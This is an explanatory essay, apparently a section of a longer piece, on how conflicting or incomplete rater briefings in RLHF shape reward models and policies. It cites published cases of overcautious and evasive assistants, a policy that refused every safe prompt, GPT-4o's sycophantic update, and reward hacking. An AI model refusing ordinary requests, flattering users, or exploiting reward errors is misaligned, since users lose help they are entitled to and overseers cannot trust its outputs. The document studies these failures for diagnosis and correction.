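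The policy can also write a third answer, Z. Suppose Z mentions the dose in one sentence, followed by three paragraphs urging the user to see a pharmacist. X and Y keep the invented scores they had after the drill.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: gives the dose | 1.20 | −1.94 | −0.74 |
| Y: refers the user to a pharmacist | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Z: does a little of both | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |

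Helpfulness raters prefer X and safety raters prefer Y, but Z wins because neither pool dislikes it much. If the developer showed all three answers to both pools, each pool would rank Z second. A developer who saw only Z might think the model had shown good judgement.

When the pools judged different kinds of prompt, the policy may follow one pool's standard on some prompts and the other's on the rest. Bai and colleagues, who collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately, suspected that their reward models first classified the prompt by kind and then scored the response accordingly. Misclassifying a prompt would make the scores unreliable, since a reward model trained on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other.

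The two kinds of prompt were also easy to tell apart. Bai and colleagues built a detector using only a language model's internal activity on helpfulness prompts. Given one prompt of each kind, it picked the harmlessness prompt as the odd one out about 85% of the time, and a version also given ten harmful examples did so about 94% of the time. The reward models could have used this difference, though the result doesn't prove that they did. A policy that has learned to rely on it will change its answer when the wording changes, even if the risk doesn't. It might state the dose when someone asks for "the maximum safe amount" and refuse when someone asks "how much is too much".

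Finally, both pools may have skipped a subject or never seen a certain kind of response. The reward models then extrapolate, and the policy can learn to give whatever responses they overrate. For instance, it might end every answer about painkillers with an emergency number because such endings scored well in conversations about self-harm. Raters from either pool would reject these answers if they saw them, so a developer can spot the problem when the reward keeps rising but fresh ratings don't.

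### How training enlarges a small bias

A bias too small to notice in the labels can still determine what the policy does. Bai and colleagues set the penalty strength b at 0.001, so low that they thought the penalty might be unnecessary. If the combined reward favours Y by only 0.01, the margin a reward model would learn from labels split 50.25% to 49.75%, then moving from even odds to always writing Y raises the average reward by 0.005. The drift is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the penalty, which is b times the drift, is only about 0.0007. The gain in reward is about seven times the penalty, and the ideal policy would favour Y by about 22,000 to 1.

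Real training is noisy and stops much earlier, so a margin this small on a single prompt might have no effect. It is more likely to matter if it favours the same behaviour on many prompts, because each update then strengthens that behaviour. Telling users to ask a professional is one such behaviour, since it fits almost any question about health, money or law.

Some habits are also easier to learn than others. Bai and colleagues point out that a policy can score well on harmful requests just by recognising and declining them, whereas a helpful answer has to be different every time. A model may therefore learn caution before helpfulness, even when the two rewards are equal in size.

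Training can exploit a reward model's errors even when all the raters had the same briefing. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They then trained policies with one reward model and compared the two models' scores. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the model used in training scored the policy higher than the other did. A gap between reward and quality is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a briefing conflict.

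### Anthropic's evasive assistants

Early in Anthropic's 2022 project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the policies too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policies' harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores were still ordinary.

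Bai and colleagues blamed the way they had collected the data. Raters on the harmlessness task chose the more harmful of two responses, which let them explore how badly the model could behave. Since the conversation continued from the chosen response, it tended to get worse. The model could learn from the labels what to avoid but not, beyond the first exchange, what a very good reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain its objections and perhaps talk the user out of the plan.

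Asking raters to choose the less harmful response instead led some to make mistakes in early versions of the task, because they found it confusing to do this while still trying to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues said the task would need clearer instructions.

The question a rater answers is part of the briefing, so on this account the briefing helped to make the models evasive. But the researchers inferred this from their data and did not test it by collecting new labels with a different question. Using more helpfulness prompts when training the policy partly solved the problem, so the mix of prompts was evidently part of the cause too. The researchers also trained one reward model on merged comparisons, so the case can't show how two separate reward models would conflict.

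Traces of the problem remained in later versions. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, one model said it had no personal opinions, then described American law and public opinion. Bai and colleagues think the American focus probably came from training in English with raters based in the United States. If so, this focus reflects who the raters were more than the instructions they received.

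*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) says more bluntly that the earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. The assistant often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. A policy that switches between helpful and evasive behaviour based on surface features might act this way, because the objectionable request would make everything after it look dangerous.

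Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. Raters who never see a good reply need better responses to choose from, while raters who like evasive replies need instructions on how to judge them. Anthropic had largely left its raters to decide what "harmful" meant, so nobody can tell whether they preferred evasion themselves or thought Anthropic did.

The new method replaced the human harmlessness labels with those of an AI grader that applied written principles. The resulting assistant explained its objections instead of giving evasive answers, and crowdworkers preferred it to assistants trained on the earlier human labels. This is encouraging for written standards, but the improvement may not be due to them alone, because the researchers also changed the judge and added a stage in which the model criticised and rewrote its own responses.

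Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had also changed the evaluators' briefing. They told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. They say this is why the model trained only to be helpful and the one trained to be both helpful and harmless didn't differ more in harmlessness. A developer who compares this year's safety scores with last year's could attribute a difference to the model when it came from a change in the evaluators' guidelines.

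### A model that refused every safe request

The closest published link between raters' instructions and a model's behaviour comes from OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The annotators had been labelling similar prompts for several months and knew the company's rules. For each prompt, an annotator used a language model to produce four responses and rated them from 1 to 7. On a request the model should refuse, a perfect refusal scored 7 and forbidden content scored 1. The instructions also asked for a diverse set of responses.

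The first policy trained on these ratings refused every safe prompt in the test set. It also got a perfect safety score, which any model that refuses everything would get. The safety ratings made up only 1% of the reward model's data, and the rest were ordinary helpfulness comparisons.

Mu and colleagues found that the instructions asked for diversity but didn't specify how many safe prompts should have a refusal among their four responses. Only a third of the data for safe prompts included a refusal as a bad example. The reward model's safety data contained three times as many refusals that deserved a high score as refusals that deserved a low one. The model then scored refusals of safe prompts almost as highly as helpful answers, which made refusing an easy way to get reward.

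To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the poorer responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The next policy no longer refused everything, which is good evidence that the missing examples caused the problem. The researchers attributed the missing examples to the instructions. That is a small inference, but they didn't test it by sending out amended instructions and comparing the results.

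The policy would have refused even if the annotators had agreed with OpenAI about every response they rated, because the gap in their briefing affected which responses existed to be rated. Measuring agreement or testing raters on gold labels would not have revealed the problem. The case involved only one pool and one reward model, so it shows how an incomplete briefing can change a model's behaviour without any conflict between pools.

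A second example from the same work looks more like the painkiller case. When ranking responses to users who mentioned self-harm, some annotators favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not help users in other countries. Mu and colleagues say that gaps like this in the instructions can make a model overcautious or judgemental. Fixing this often means relabelling the data or collecting more, which is slow and expensive. The team audited samples of the labels every week for such gaps, but sometimes found a problem only after training the policy.

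Mu and colleagues proposed a method that needs far fewer human labels. They broke OpenAI's rules into simple statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". An AI grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and these estimates adjust the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + sum of (weight × probability that the statement is true)

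The researchers chose the weights so that the total reward ranked the ideal response above the flawed ones. The second part of the reward exists to correct the first, so a conflict between them shows up while the developer is fitting the weights. This differs from adding the scores of two pools' reward models, which are each trained without reference to the other. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

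Researchers on the team then compared three policies without knowing which was which:

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings, after the repair | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even after the repair, the policy trained on human ratings refused about 15% of safe prompts. The policy trained with the rules was slightly less safe but answered most of the safe prompts that the first had refused. The two methods differed in their training examples as well as their rewards, so the table doesn't measure the harm done by the annotators' briefing.

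A reward model trained on outdated safety data produced a policy that refused too often, and adding rules reduced the problem. A plausible cause is that raters labelled the old data under earlier guidelines, and so were briefed differently from later raters, although the data may have had other faults.

The method still depends on somebody deciding what the ideal response is. The example rules covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so a developer who used them unchanged would have no rule about painkillers.

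### GPT-4o and the users' votes

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

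Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. To see how this can happen, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and two changes each favour the flattering answer by 0.6. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.4 ahead, but together they put the flattering answer 0.2 ahead.

Users who vote on answers receive no briefing. A thumbs-down can mean that the answer was wrong, too long or unwelcome, and OpenAI acknowledged that users sometimes favour agreeable responses. The episode therefore shows a conflict between sources of reward, but it isn't evidence about differently briefed pools. OpenAI's account of the cause is also an early assessment. The company said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

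OpenAI's checks missed the update's sycophancy because none of the tests required for release measured it. Checks on a model trained with differently briefed rater pools could fail for the same reason. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

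### What contractors have reported

Reports from raters, mostly at Google, give some idea of how briefings work in practice. According to Fortune (2023), raters working on the chatbot Bard used six-point guidelines to decide whether a response was helpful. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes instructions to judge some answers from current knowledge or a quick web search, which include the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." Raters sometimes had as little as three minutes. One example in the training documents asked them to judge Bard's advice on the dose of a medicine.

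Those instructions specify how much to check, but a rater who is still unsure about a dose after three minutes also needs to know which answer to prefer. One rater might choose the answer that sounds more confident, and another might choose the one that sends the user to a pharmacist.

In December 2024, Google stopped letting contractors on Gemini, Bard's successor, skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Android Authority reports that Google defended the change by saying that many different factors shape the feedback it wants. Nvidia, by contrast, told raters in its HelpSteer3 guidelines to skip requests for medical advice. If a developer merged labels from before and after a change like Google's, its reward model would learn from both specialists' judgements and laypeople's guesses, including on medical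 questions, with nothing to distinguish them.

A Guardian investigation in September 2025 described the work at GlobalLogic, the contractor that supplied many of Google's raters. One worker describes choosing the response that best fitted the guidelines and rating it for violations, in an extract reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Ten workers told the newspaper that they worked in silos under ever tighter deadlines, according to Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions*. People working in silos can't easily notice that another team has different instructions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, also covers unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among American data workers.

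None of this links an instruction to something a chatbot did. Google said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* that the ratings help to measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". The ratings could still have an indirect effect, since a company may change a model because its ratings are poor, but outsiders can't check this.

Reports from 2026 suggest that labels may also depart from a briefing when raters use AI to do their work. Cox (2026) used leaked documents in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* to show that people still read ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models. Later that month, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI has thousands of contractors and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. If enough raters in one pool let a chatbot make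 their judgements, the pool's labels will reflect how the chatbot interprets the guidelines. The developer could easily attribute the resulting difference between two pools to their briefings.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

A refusal may be exactly what the developer intended, and it may not come from the trained model. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 says that the company chose a wide safety margin for the separate classifiers that screen for cyberattacks, and that it expects them to go on blocking some harmless requests. No rater's label is involved in the block itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six commercial models screened in August 2026 rarely failed the older tests of over-refusal. The screening counted blocks by the companies' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals,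 because nothing a user says next can change a block.

Counting refusals also doesn't show whether each one was right. A model that declines only the risky questions could have the same refusal rate as one that declines at random. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests 19 leading models on biological research questions and finds that refusal rates misrank them. Its questions include both harmless drug targets and proteins linked to pathogens.

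The mix of training prompts can change a model's behaviour even when the reward stays fixed. While training the policy, Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. A developer who added dangerous prompts could therefore get a more cautious model even if no one changed the raters' briefings.

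The starting model also matters. Mu and colleagues usually began by training the model to imitate ideal responses. When they skipped this step and used the same rule-based rewards, the policy refused more safe requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) looks for the cause of false refusals in the example responses. Moving the refusal statement, or training only on the reasons for refusing, hardly affected the models' general abilities. If the form of the examples produces false refusals, a model could be overcautious before any rater compares two of its answers.

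Standing instructions can also change a model's behaviour after training. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports very low rates of over-refusal on several kinds of ordinary prompt, but some worse responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely addressed these responses by editing the instructions given to the model on Anthropic's website. An investigator who tests the model there might therefore be measuring the effect of those instructions rather than of training.

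Reward hacking, where the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates, is harder to distinguish from a briefing problem because both act through the reward. Developers can test for it by showing the policy's answers to the raters who supplied the labels. If the safety pool still prefers the referral to a pharmacist, the reward model has learned the pool's standard correctly, and the developer should look at the briefing or the raters' values. If the pool dislikes the answer, the reward model doesn't reflect what its raters want. The test isn't perfect, because raters can reward bad answers that they haven't checked. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

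### Tying a behaviour to a briefing

An investigator who suspects that different briefings caused a behaviour would need to trace it back through the pipeline. A dated record should show that the pools had different instructions on the subject when they labelled the pairs. The pools' labels should differ on relevant pairs, and their reward models' scores should differ in the same direction on new pairs. The policy should then be more cautious on that subject than on similar subjects that both briefings covered. If the assistant refused to state painkiller doses and also refused to explain how to change a fuse, the line about medicines missing from one briefing would be a poor explanation.

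Even a match at every stage would only be a correlation, because the pools' members or prompts might differ in the same way as their instructions. To settle the matter, the developer would have to run the experiment that is still missing, in which two safety pools' briefings differ by that one line and everything else is the same. It would need to repeat each training run several times. Mu and colleagues found the results of policy training so variable that they averaged five versions from near the end of each run, but that average doesn't show how much a second run from the beginning would differ.

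## Finding a briefing difference and correcting it

A developer can test whether a briefing changed the labels by having both rater pools judge the same items under both briefings. This separates the effect of the briefing from the effect of who the raters are, and it does not require training a model. Correcting the difference is harder because most statistical corrections assume that the pools rank responses in the same order.

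### The crossed test

Suppose the items are pairs of responses to health questions, and the developer counts how often raters choose the more cautious response. These are invented results:

| | Briefing 1 | Briefing 2 | Effect of the briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | 40% | 65% | 25 points |
| Pool B | 45% | 70% | 25 points |
| Effect of the pool | 5 points | 5 points | |

Switching either pool from briefing 1 to briefing 2 adds 25 points, and replacing pool A with pool B adds 5 under either briefing. In normal production, pool A works only under briefing 1 and pool B only under briefing 2, so the developer sees 40% and 70% and doesn't know what causes the 30-point gap. It might replace pool B with less cautious people, but that would remove at most 5 points if the new raters were like pool A's.

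The effect of a briefing can also differ between pools. If pool B chose the cautious response 90% of the time under briefing 2, the briefing would add 25 percentage points in one pool and 45 in the other. The developer would then want to know what pool B reads into briefing 2 that pool A doesn't.

Raters can't forget a briefing, so the same people shouldn't work under both. The developer should split each pool at random and give each half one briefing, preferably using new recruits from the same sources. With 20 raters for each combination of pool and briefing and 100 pairs per rater, the standard error of each effect is about 1.9 points if rho is 0.02 and about 3.5 points if it is 0.1. At the higher rho, the briefing's effect would still be obvious, but the developer could easily mistake the 5-point difference between the pools for chance.

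An average can also hide a conflict. Two differently briefed pools might each choose the cautious response 50% of the time but disagree on every pair, so the developer should compare the results by item or at least by subject.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses simulated ratings to show how to analyse a crossed test of AI graders. Each of three models scores 120 written requests five times under each of four wordings of the same rubric. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. The generalizability coefficient is a stricter measure because it also counts differences in how models or wordings rank the requests as error. For a single rating, this coefficient is only 0.74. Repeating the rating five times with the same model and wording raises it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models and two wordings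 raise it to 0.88.

The analysis separates wordings that raise or lower every score from wordings that change the order of the responses. The second kind has the main effect on a reward model trained on comparisons. But Kishore assumes that all the wordings express the same question, and treats one that adds a criterion as a different instrument. Averaging over two conflicting briefings would therefore mix answers to two different questions, even if the result looked reliable.

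Nobody appears to have published a full crossed test with two pools of human raters. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (2022) reports part of such a test. Crowdworkers marked the words in a text that mattered most for a given answer, and the researchers compared agreement among workers who had the same instructions with agreement between workers who had different ones. Workers with vague instructions agreed poorly even with others who had the same instructions, and adding examples didn't help. Low agreement between two pools therefore doesn't prove that their briefings conflict, since one may just be vague.

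### Consistent raters who read the question differently

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, use the word "helpful" to show how it can fail. If one rater takes it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third something the user can act on, they are answering three different questions even though the wording is the same.

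A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same answers next month, even if the developer swaps the two responses or rewords the request. If the whole pool reads the word this way, the raters will also agree with each other. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore say that consistency checks alone can't detect the problem.

Differential item functioning analysis looks for items that two groups answer differently even after allowing for their general tendencies. Suppose two rater pools judge whether individual responses are harmful. On most subjects, pool A flags 10% and pool B flags 20%, so pool B's odds of flagging a response are 2.25 times pool A's. On medicines, pool A still flags 10% but pool B flags 80%, which makes pool B's odds 36 times pool A's. Dividing 36 by 2.25 leaves a factor of 16 that pool B's general severity can't explain.

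This points the developer to medicines but doesn't show that the briefing is the cause, because pool B's members might worry more about medicines. The method also needs some subjects on which the pools use the same standard. If pool B had misread "harmful" to the same degree on every subject, it would just look stricter.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, ran a similar analysis on nine AI models' answers to ten questions about hateful comments. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the answers differed significantly from what the model's general severity predicted. The models called comments "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were generally less ready to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. On the question about violence, the models agreed well with each other (alpha 0.758) even though the steps on the answer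 scale were out of order.

Asking raters what they think a question means is more direct. In cognitive interviewing, survey researchers test and revise questions until most people understand them the same way. Eckman and colleagues recommend such testing for labelling instructions, followed by a small pilot. In the painkiller case, the developer could ask a few safety raters to explain aloud why they chose Y. If they said they weren't sure whether medicines counted, the developer would have found the gap without statistics.

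### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They examined 44 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, where someone had scored an identical response at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. They sorted the cases into four types:

| Type | Example of one person's scores | Share of cases | Suggested remedy |
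|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a reply to "Hello" | 57% | Exclude the label or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about a celebrity as a role model | 32% | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artefact: the task or the rater's attention failed | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 9% | Fix the task or screen the raters |
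| Genuine preference, perhaps still unsettled | 63 and 85 for agreement with a political statement | 2% | Train on the label |

The researchers assigned the types by judgement and looked only at cases where the scores had changed, so the percentages don't show how common each type is in ordinary preference data. A gap in a briefing is closest to the third row, but if raters fill the gap in the same way every time, this method won't select their labels for inspection.

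Ghafouri and colleagues' headline result concerns PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were. They report that removing the less consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix gives 17 prompts, or about 11%. The appendix gives another 11 for the opposite test, which kept only the less consistent raters, so the 18.6% seems to be the two results added together.

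The more consistent half also rated the prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The paper describes this difference as the shift that filtering causes, but removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares the variation in a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the variation across random sets of prompts. Someone who sees large differences between prompts on the same theme can therefore look inconsistent. A safety rater who accepts ordinary doses and rejects dangerous ones would vary more on medicines than a rater who rejects both, so this filter could remove raters who judge as the developer wants. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

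They also surveyed 15 people, who rated two pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. The average rating moved by 17.7 points, but the change was statistically significant for only one of the pairs. Two participants (about 13%) changed a rating by 15 points or more. So few large changes seem unlikely to produce such a large average shift. The survey varied the prompts people judged, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about the effect of a briefing.

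### Anchor items and severity

When two pools score different responses, the developer can't tell whether the lower scores come from a harsher pool or worse responses. Anchor items, which every pool judges, provide the missing link. A common way to use them is the many-facet Rasch model, which puts responses, raters and criteria on one scale:

log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − step k

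The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives a response a score of k instead of the score just below it. Quality belongs to the response, severity to the rater and difficulty to the criterion. Step k is how hard it is to move up to score k. If the right side equals 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the higher score. If the rater were one unit more severe, the odds would be even.

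*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits this model separately to human and AI ratings of summaries. Separate fits don't share a zero point, so a severity of 0.5 in one can't be compared directly with 0.5 in the other. Sachdeva and Boudol solved this for one set of results by fixing the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings. They could then compare the AI models with the human raters, and found that all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person.

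In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) gave each of 11,143 crowdworkers 26 comments to rate, including 6 anchors from a shared reference set that ranged from supportive speech to calls for genocide. Each of the other comments went to about four people, and this overlap linked the raters further. The researchers could then estimate how readily each person flagged hateful content and adjust the comments' scores accordingly.

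Under this model, raters don't have to agree. A severe rater and a lenient one should give the same comment different scores, and the model can correct for the difference if each rater applies a stable standard.

This correction has no effect on preference labels, because severity that applies equally to both responses cancels in a comparison. But the safety pool is severe only about X. The developer could add a term for this, as Sachdeva and Boudol did for particular questions and for comments about particular groups. With enough anchor pairs about medicines, it could estimate how strongly the safety pool dislikes stated doses and subtract that amount. The same calculation could also move the other pool towards the safety pool's standard, so the developer would still have to decide which pool's standard is right.

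### Adjusting each rater's scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects differences in how people use a rating scale without retraining the reward model. The method predicts each rater's scores from a shared reward model with a straight line:

predicted score = slope × reward + offset

A rater with a high offset gives high scores in general, and one with a steep slope spreads scores widely. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method pulls ("shrinks") each rater's slope towards the average:

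adjusted slope = w × rater's own slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = t / (t + v)

Here t is the variance of the true slopes across raters, and v is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose a rater's own slope is 12 and the average is 8. If t and v are equal, w is 0.5 and the adjusted slope is 10. With four times as many ratings, v falls to about a quarter of its previous value, w rises to 0.8 and the adjusted slope becomes 11.2. Offsets are adjusted in the same way.

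On PRISM, with 1,394 raters, this reduced the typical error in predicting a person's scores by 8.58% compared with using one line for everybody. On PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46% on PRISM, so most of the benefit there came from correcting for how generously each person scores overall. When Raj tested the method on whole conversations held out of the fitting, the reduction fell to 5.88%. The method needs at least five ratings per person, and with about three it did worse than the single line.

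The method also failed badly with some base models. These tests used HelpSteer2, which doesn't identify its raters, so Raj treated its five scoring criteria as if they were raters. After training to predict coherence, the method reduced the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The cause isn't known. These failures are a reason for caution, but they don't show how well the method would work on a pool of real raters.

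The test on MultiPref may be more relevant, because its raters compared responses, as most developers' raters do. The error fell by only 0.47%, although a formula based on the method's assumptions had predicted a drop of 17.96%. Raj concludes that the method doesn't suit this kind of data.

### Why rescaling can't reverse a ranking

Raj proves that the adjustment keeps every ranking the same if the slope is positive, because multiplying two rewards by the same positive number and adding the same offset to both doesn't change their order. One of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope, but the share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% both before and after the correction.

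The drilled safety model scores X at −1.94 and Y at 1.00. Multiplying both scores by a positive slope a and adding an offset b gives −1.94a + b and a + b, so Y still leads by 2.94a. A small positive slope shrinks the lead but can't reverse it. Only a negative slope would put X ahead, and it would also reverse the safety model's ranking on every other question, including the one about the burglar alarm.

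Standardising scores has the same limit. If two well-trained pools have opposite standards on 30 of 100 pairs, standardising their scores will not change that. Rescaling can change which response has the higher weighted sum, but only as changing the weights would.

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on them, a procedure that the proof doesn't cover. Accuracy on new people's preferences rose by 12.90 percentage points with one model and 8.81 with another. The new labels came from the corrected reward model, not from people with a better briefing, so if that model had learned to score Y higher, relabelling would reproduce the mistake.

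### Giving the reward model the briefing

A developer could also include the briefing in the reward model's input, so that it is no longer hidden context. The reward model would learn how raters judge under each briefing. The developer would then train the policy using only the reward model's scores under the approved briefing.

No published experiment appears to have tested this. In the nearest example, Kennedy and colleagues gave their language model each rater's estimated severity along with the comment. The model could then learn that the same comment gets different labels from severe and lenient raters. Their published comparison doesn't isolate how much this input helped, and a severity estimate contains much less information than a briefing.

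In ordinary production data, the briefing and the pool always change together. A reward model trained on only the two matching combinations from the crossed example would learn 40% for briefing 1 and 70% for briefing 2. Switching its input from briefing 2 to briefing 1 would then lower its prediction by 30 percentage points, 5 of which are due to the difference between the pools. Adding labels from the other two combinations would let the model separate the effects.

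The painkiller case needs the safety pool's question combined with the line about medicines that only the helpfulness pool received, and no rater has worked under that combination. The reward model might correctly predict from the text how safety raters would apply the line. The line might also have no effect on its scores, just as reversing the meaning of the AI grader's criterion rarely changed its verdict. To find out which, the developer would need labels from safety raters who had read the line.

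### Rewriting the briefing and relabelling

The remaining option is for the developer to decide what the rule should be, tell both pools and collect the affected labels again. Unlike the statistical corrections, rewriting the briefing applies the developer's own decision about medicines. The new instruction could be that stating an ordinary dose, with warnings, isn't harmful. Raters should also get practice pairs with feedback.

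Ghafouri and colleagues recommend treating labelling as a cycle of collecting data, finding problem items and revising the instructions. With two pools, both need the revised instructions at the same time, and the developer should record which version applied to each label. Otherwise the old safety labels stay in the data and keep training the reward model to treat doses as harmful.

A new line in the briefing can also change how raters judge other subjects. Raters told to accept ordinary doses of painkillers might become more relaxed about sleeping pills or about taking several medicines together. Before using the new labels, the developer could give some raters the old briefing and others the new one, then have both groups judge anchor pairs on those subjects. If the new line works as intended, only the judgements about ordinary doses of painkillers should change much.

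A better briefing won't remove differences in values. In the crossed example, giving both pools the same briefing would reduce the gap from 30 points to 5. If the developer wants one standard, it can reduce the remaining gap with frame-of-reference training or by choosing different raters.

### When the pools should differ

Sometimes the developer should leave the remaining 5 points uncorrected. If it hired the pools to learn what different communities think, or to represent them, low agreement might be a correct result, and training everyone to give the same answer would erase the information it paid for.

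In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose a way to preserve such disagreement. The developer trains a small set of weighted reward models instead of one. The set is pairwise calibrated if the weighted share of reward models that prefer a response always equals the share of raters who prefer it. For example, if 80% of raters choose Y, four of five equally weighted reward models should score Y higher.

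Each reward model then trains its own policy. The system could show users several answers, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed for a given average error doesn't depend on the number of raters. Halving the permitted squared error roughly doubles the number of models the proof guarantees to be enough.

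The method works without records of who gave which label, which makes it practical but also unable to detect a faulty briefing. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences could produce the same percentages. If four in five safety raters choose Y because nobody told them about medicines, the set of reward models will reproduce the effect of that omission just as it would reproduce a moral disagreement. Random selection would then send most users to a pharmacist because of the omission.

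A developer who wants to preserve disagreement therefore still has a reason to give both rater pools the same question and briefing, because any remaining differences are then more likely to come from the raters themselves.

Correcting a briefing is difficult when communities disagree about what the question means. Suppose most people in one pool believe that a machine harms users whenever it gives medical advice. A briefing that defines ordinary doses as harmless would stop them from expressing that belief. If raters instead answered two questions, whether the dose is correct and whether an assistant should state it, both pools could agree on the fact and still disagree about the policy.

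### What the checks and corrections cost

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating some items adds 5–10% to the cost of labelling, and that testing different wordings as well raises the added cost to 15–25%. Only their most expensive level, which adds 50% or more, checks whether different groups interpret the criteria the same way. It includes interviews with 10 to 20 raters and repeats up to 30% of the items.

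A developer who suspects a particular gap can get by with much less work. The table assumes a project with 10,000 labels, which would cost $5,000 at their planning price of $0.50 per judgement. The first row is their example, and the others apply the same price to invented designs.

| Step | Extra judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same raters 5% of the items again | 500 | $250 |
| Send 100 anchor pairs to five raters in each pool | 1,000 | $500 |
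| Crossed test with 20 raters per combination, 20 pairs each | 1,600 | $800 |
| The same crossed test with 100 pairs each | 8,000 | $4,000 |
| Relabel 400 pairs about medicines under a new briefing | 400 | $200 |

These prices leave out recruitment, training and expert raters' higher pay. The smaller crossed test is usually better value. With a rho of 0.02, using 20 pairs per rater instead of 100 raises the standard error only from 1.9 to 2.8 points, because extra judgements from the same people add little precision. The pairs have to cover the subject in dispute.

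Relabelling the pairs about medicines costs less than either crossed test, so the developer should start by comparing the two briefings. If only one has a line about medicines, the developer can add it to the other and relabel the pairs without first measuring how much damage the omission did. A crossed test is more useful when the briefings look compatible but the pools disagree on anchor items, or when the developer is about to replace a pool that may only have been following its instructions.

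Relabelling also means retraining the safety reward model and then the policy, which can cost far more than the labels. Raj's correction avoids retraining the reward model and needs little computing, but it requires numerical scores and a record of which rater gave each one, and many preference datasets have neither. For the painkiller question, the correction would save money only by leaving Y ahead of X in the safety model's scores.
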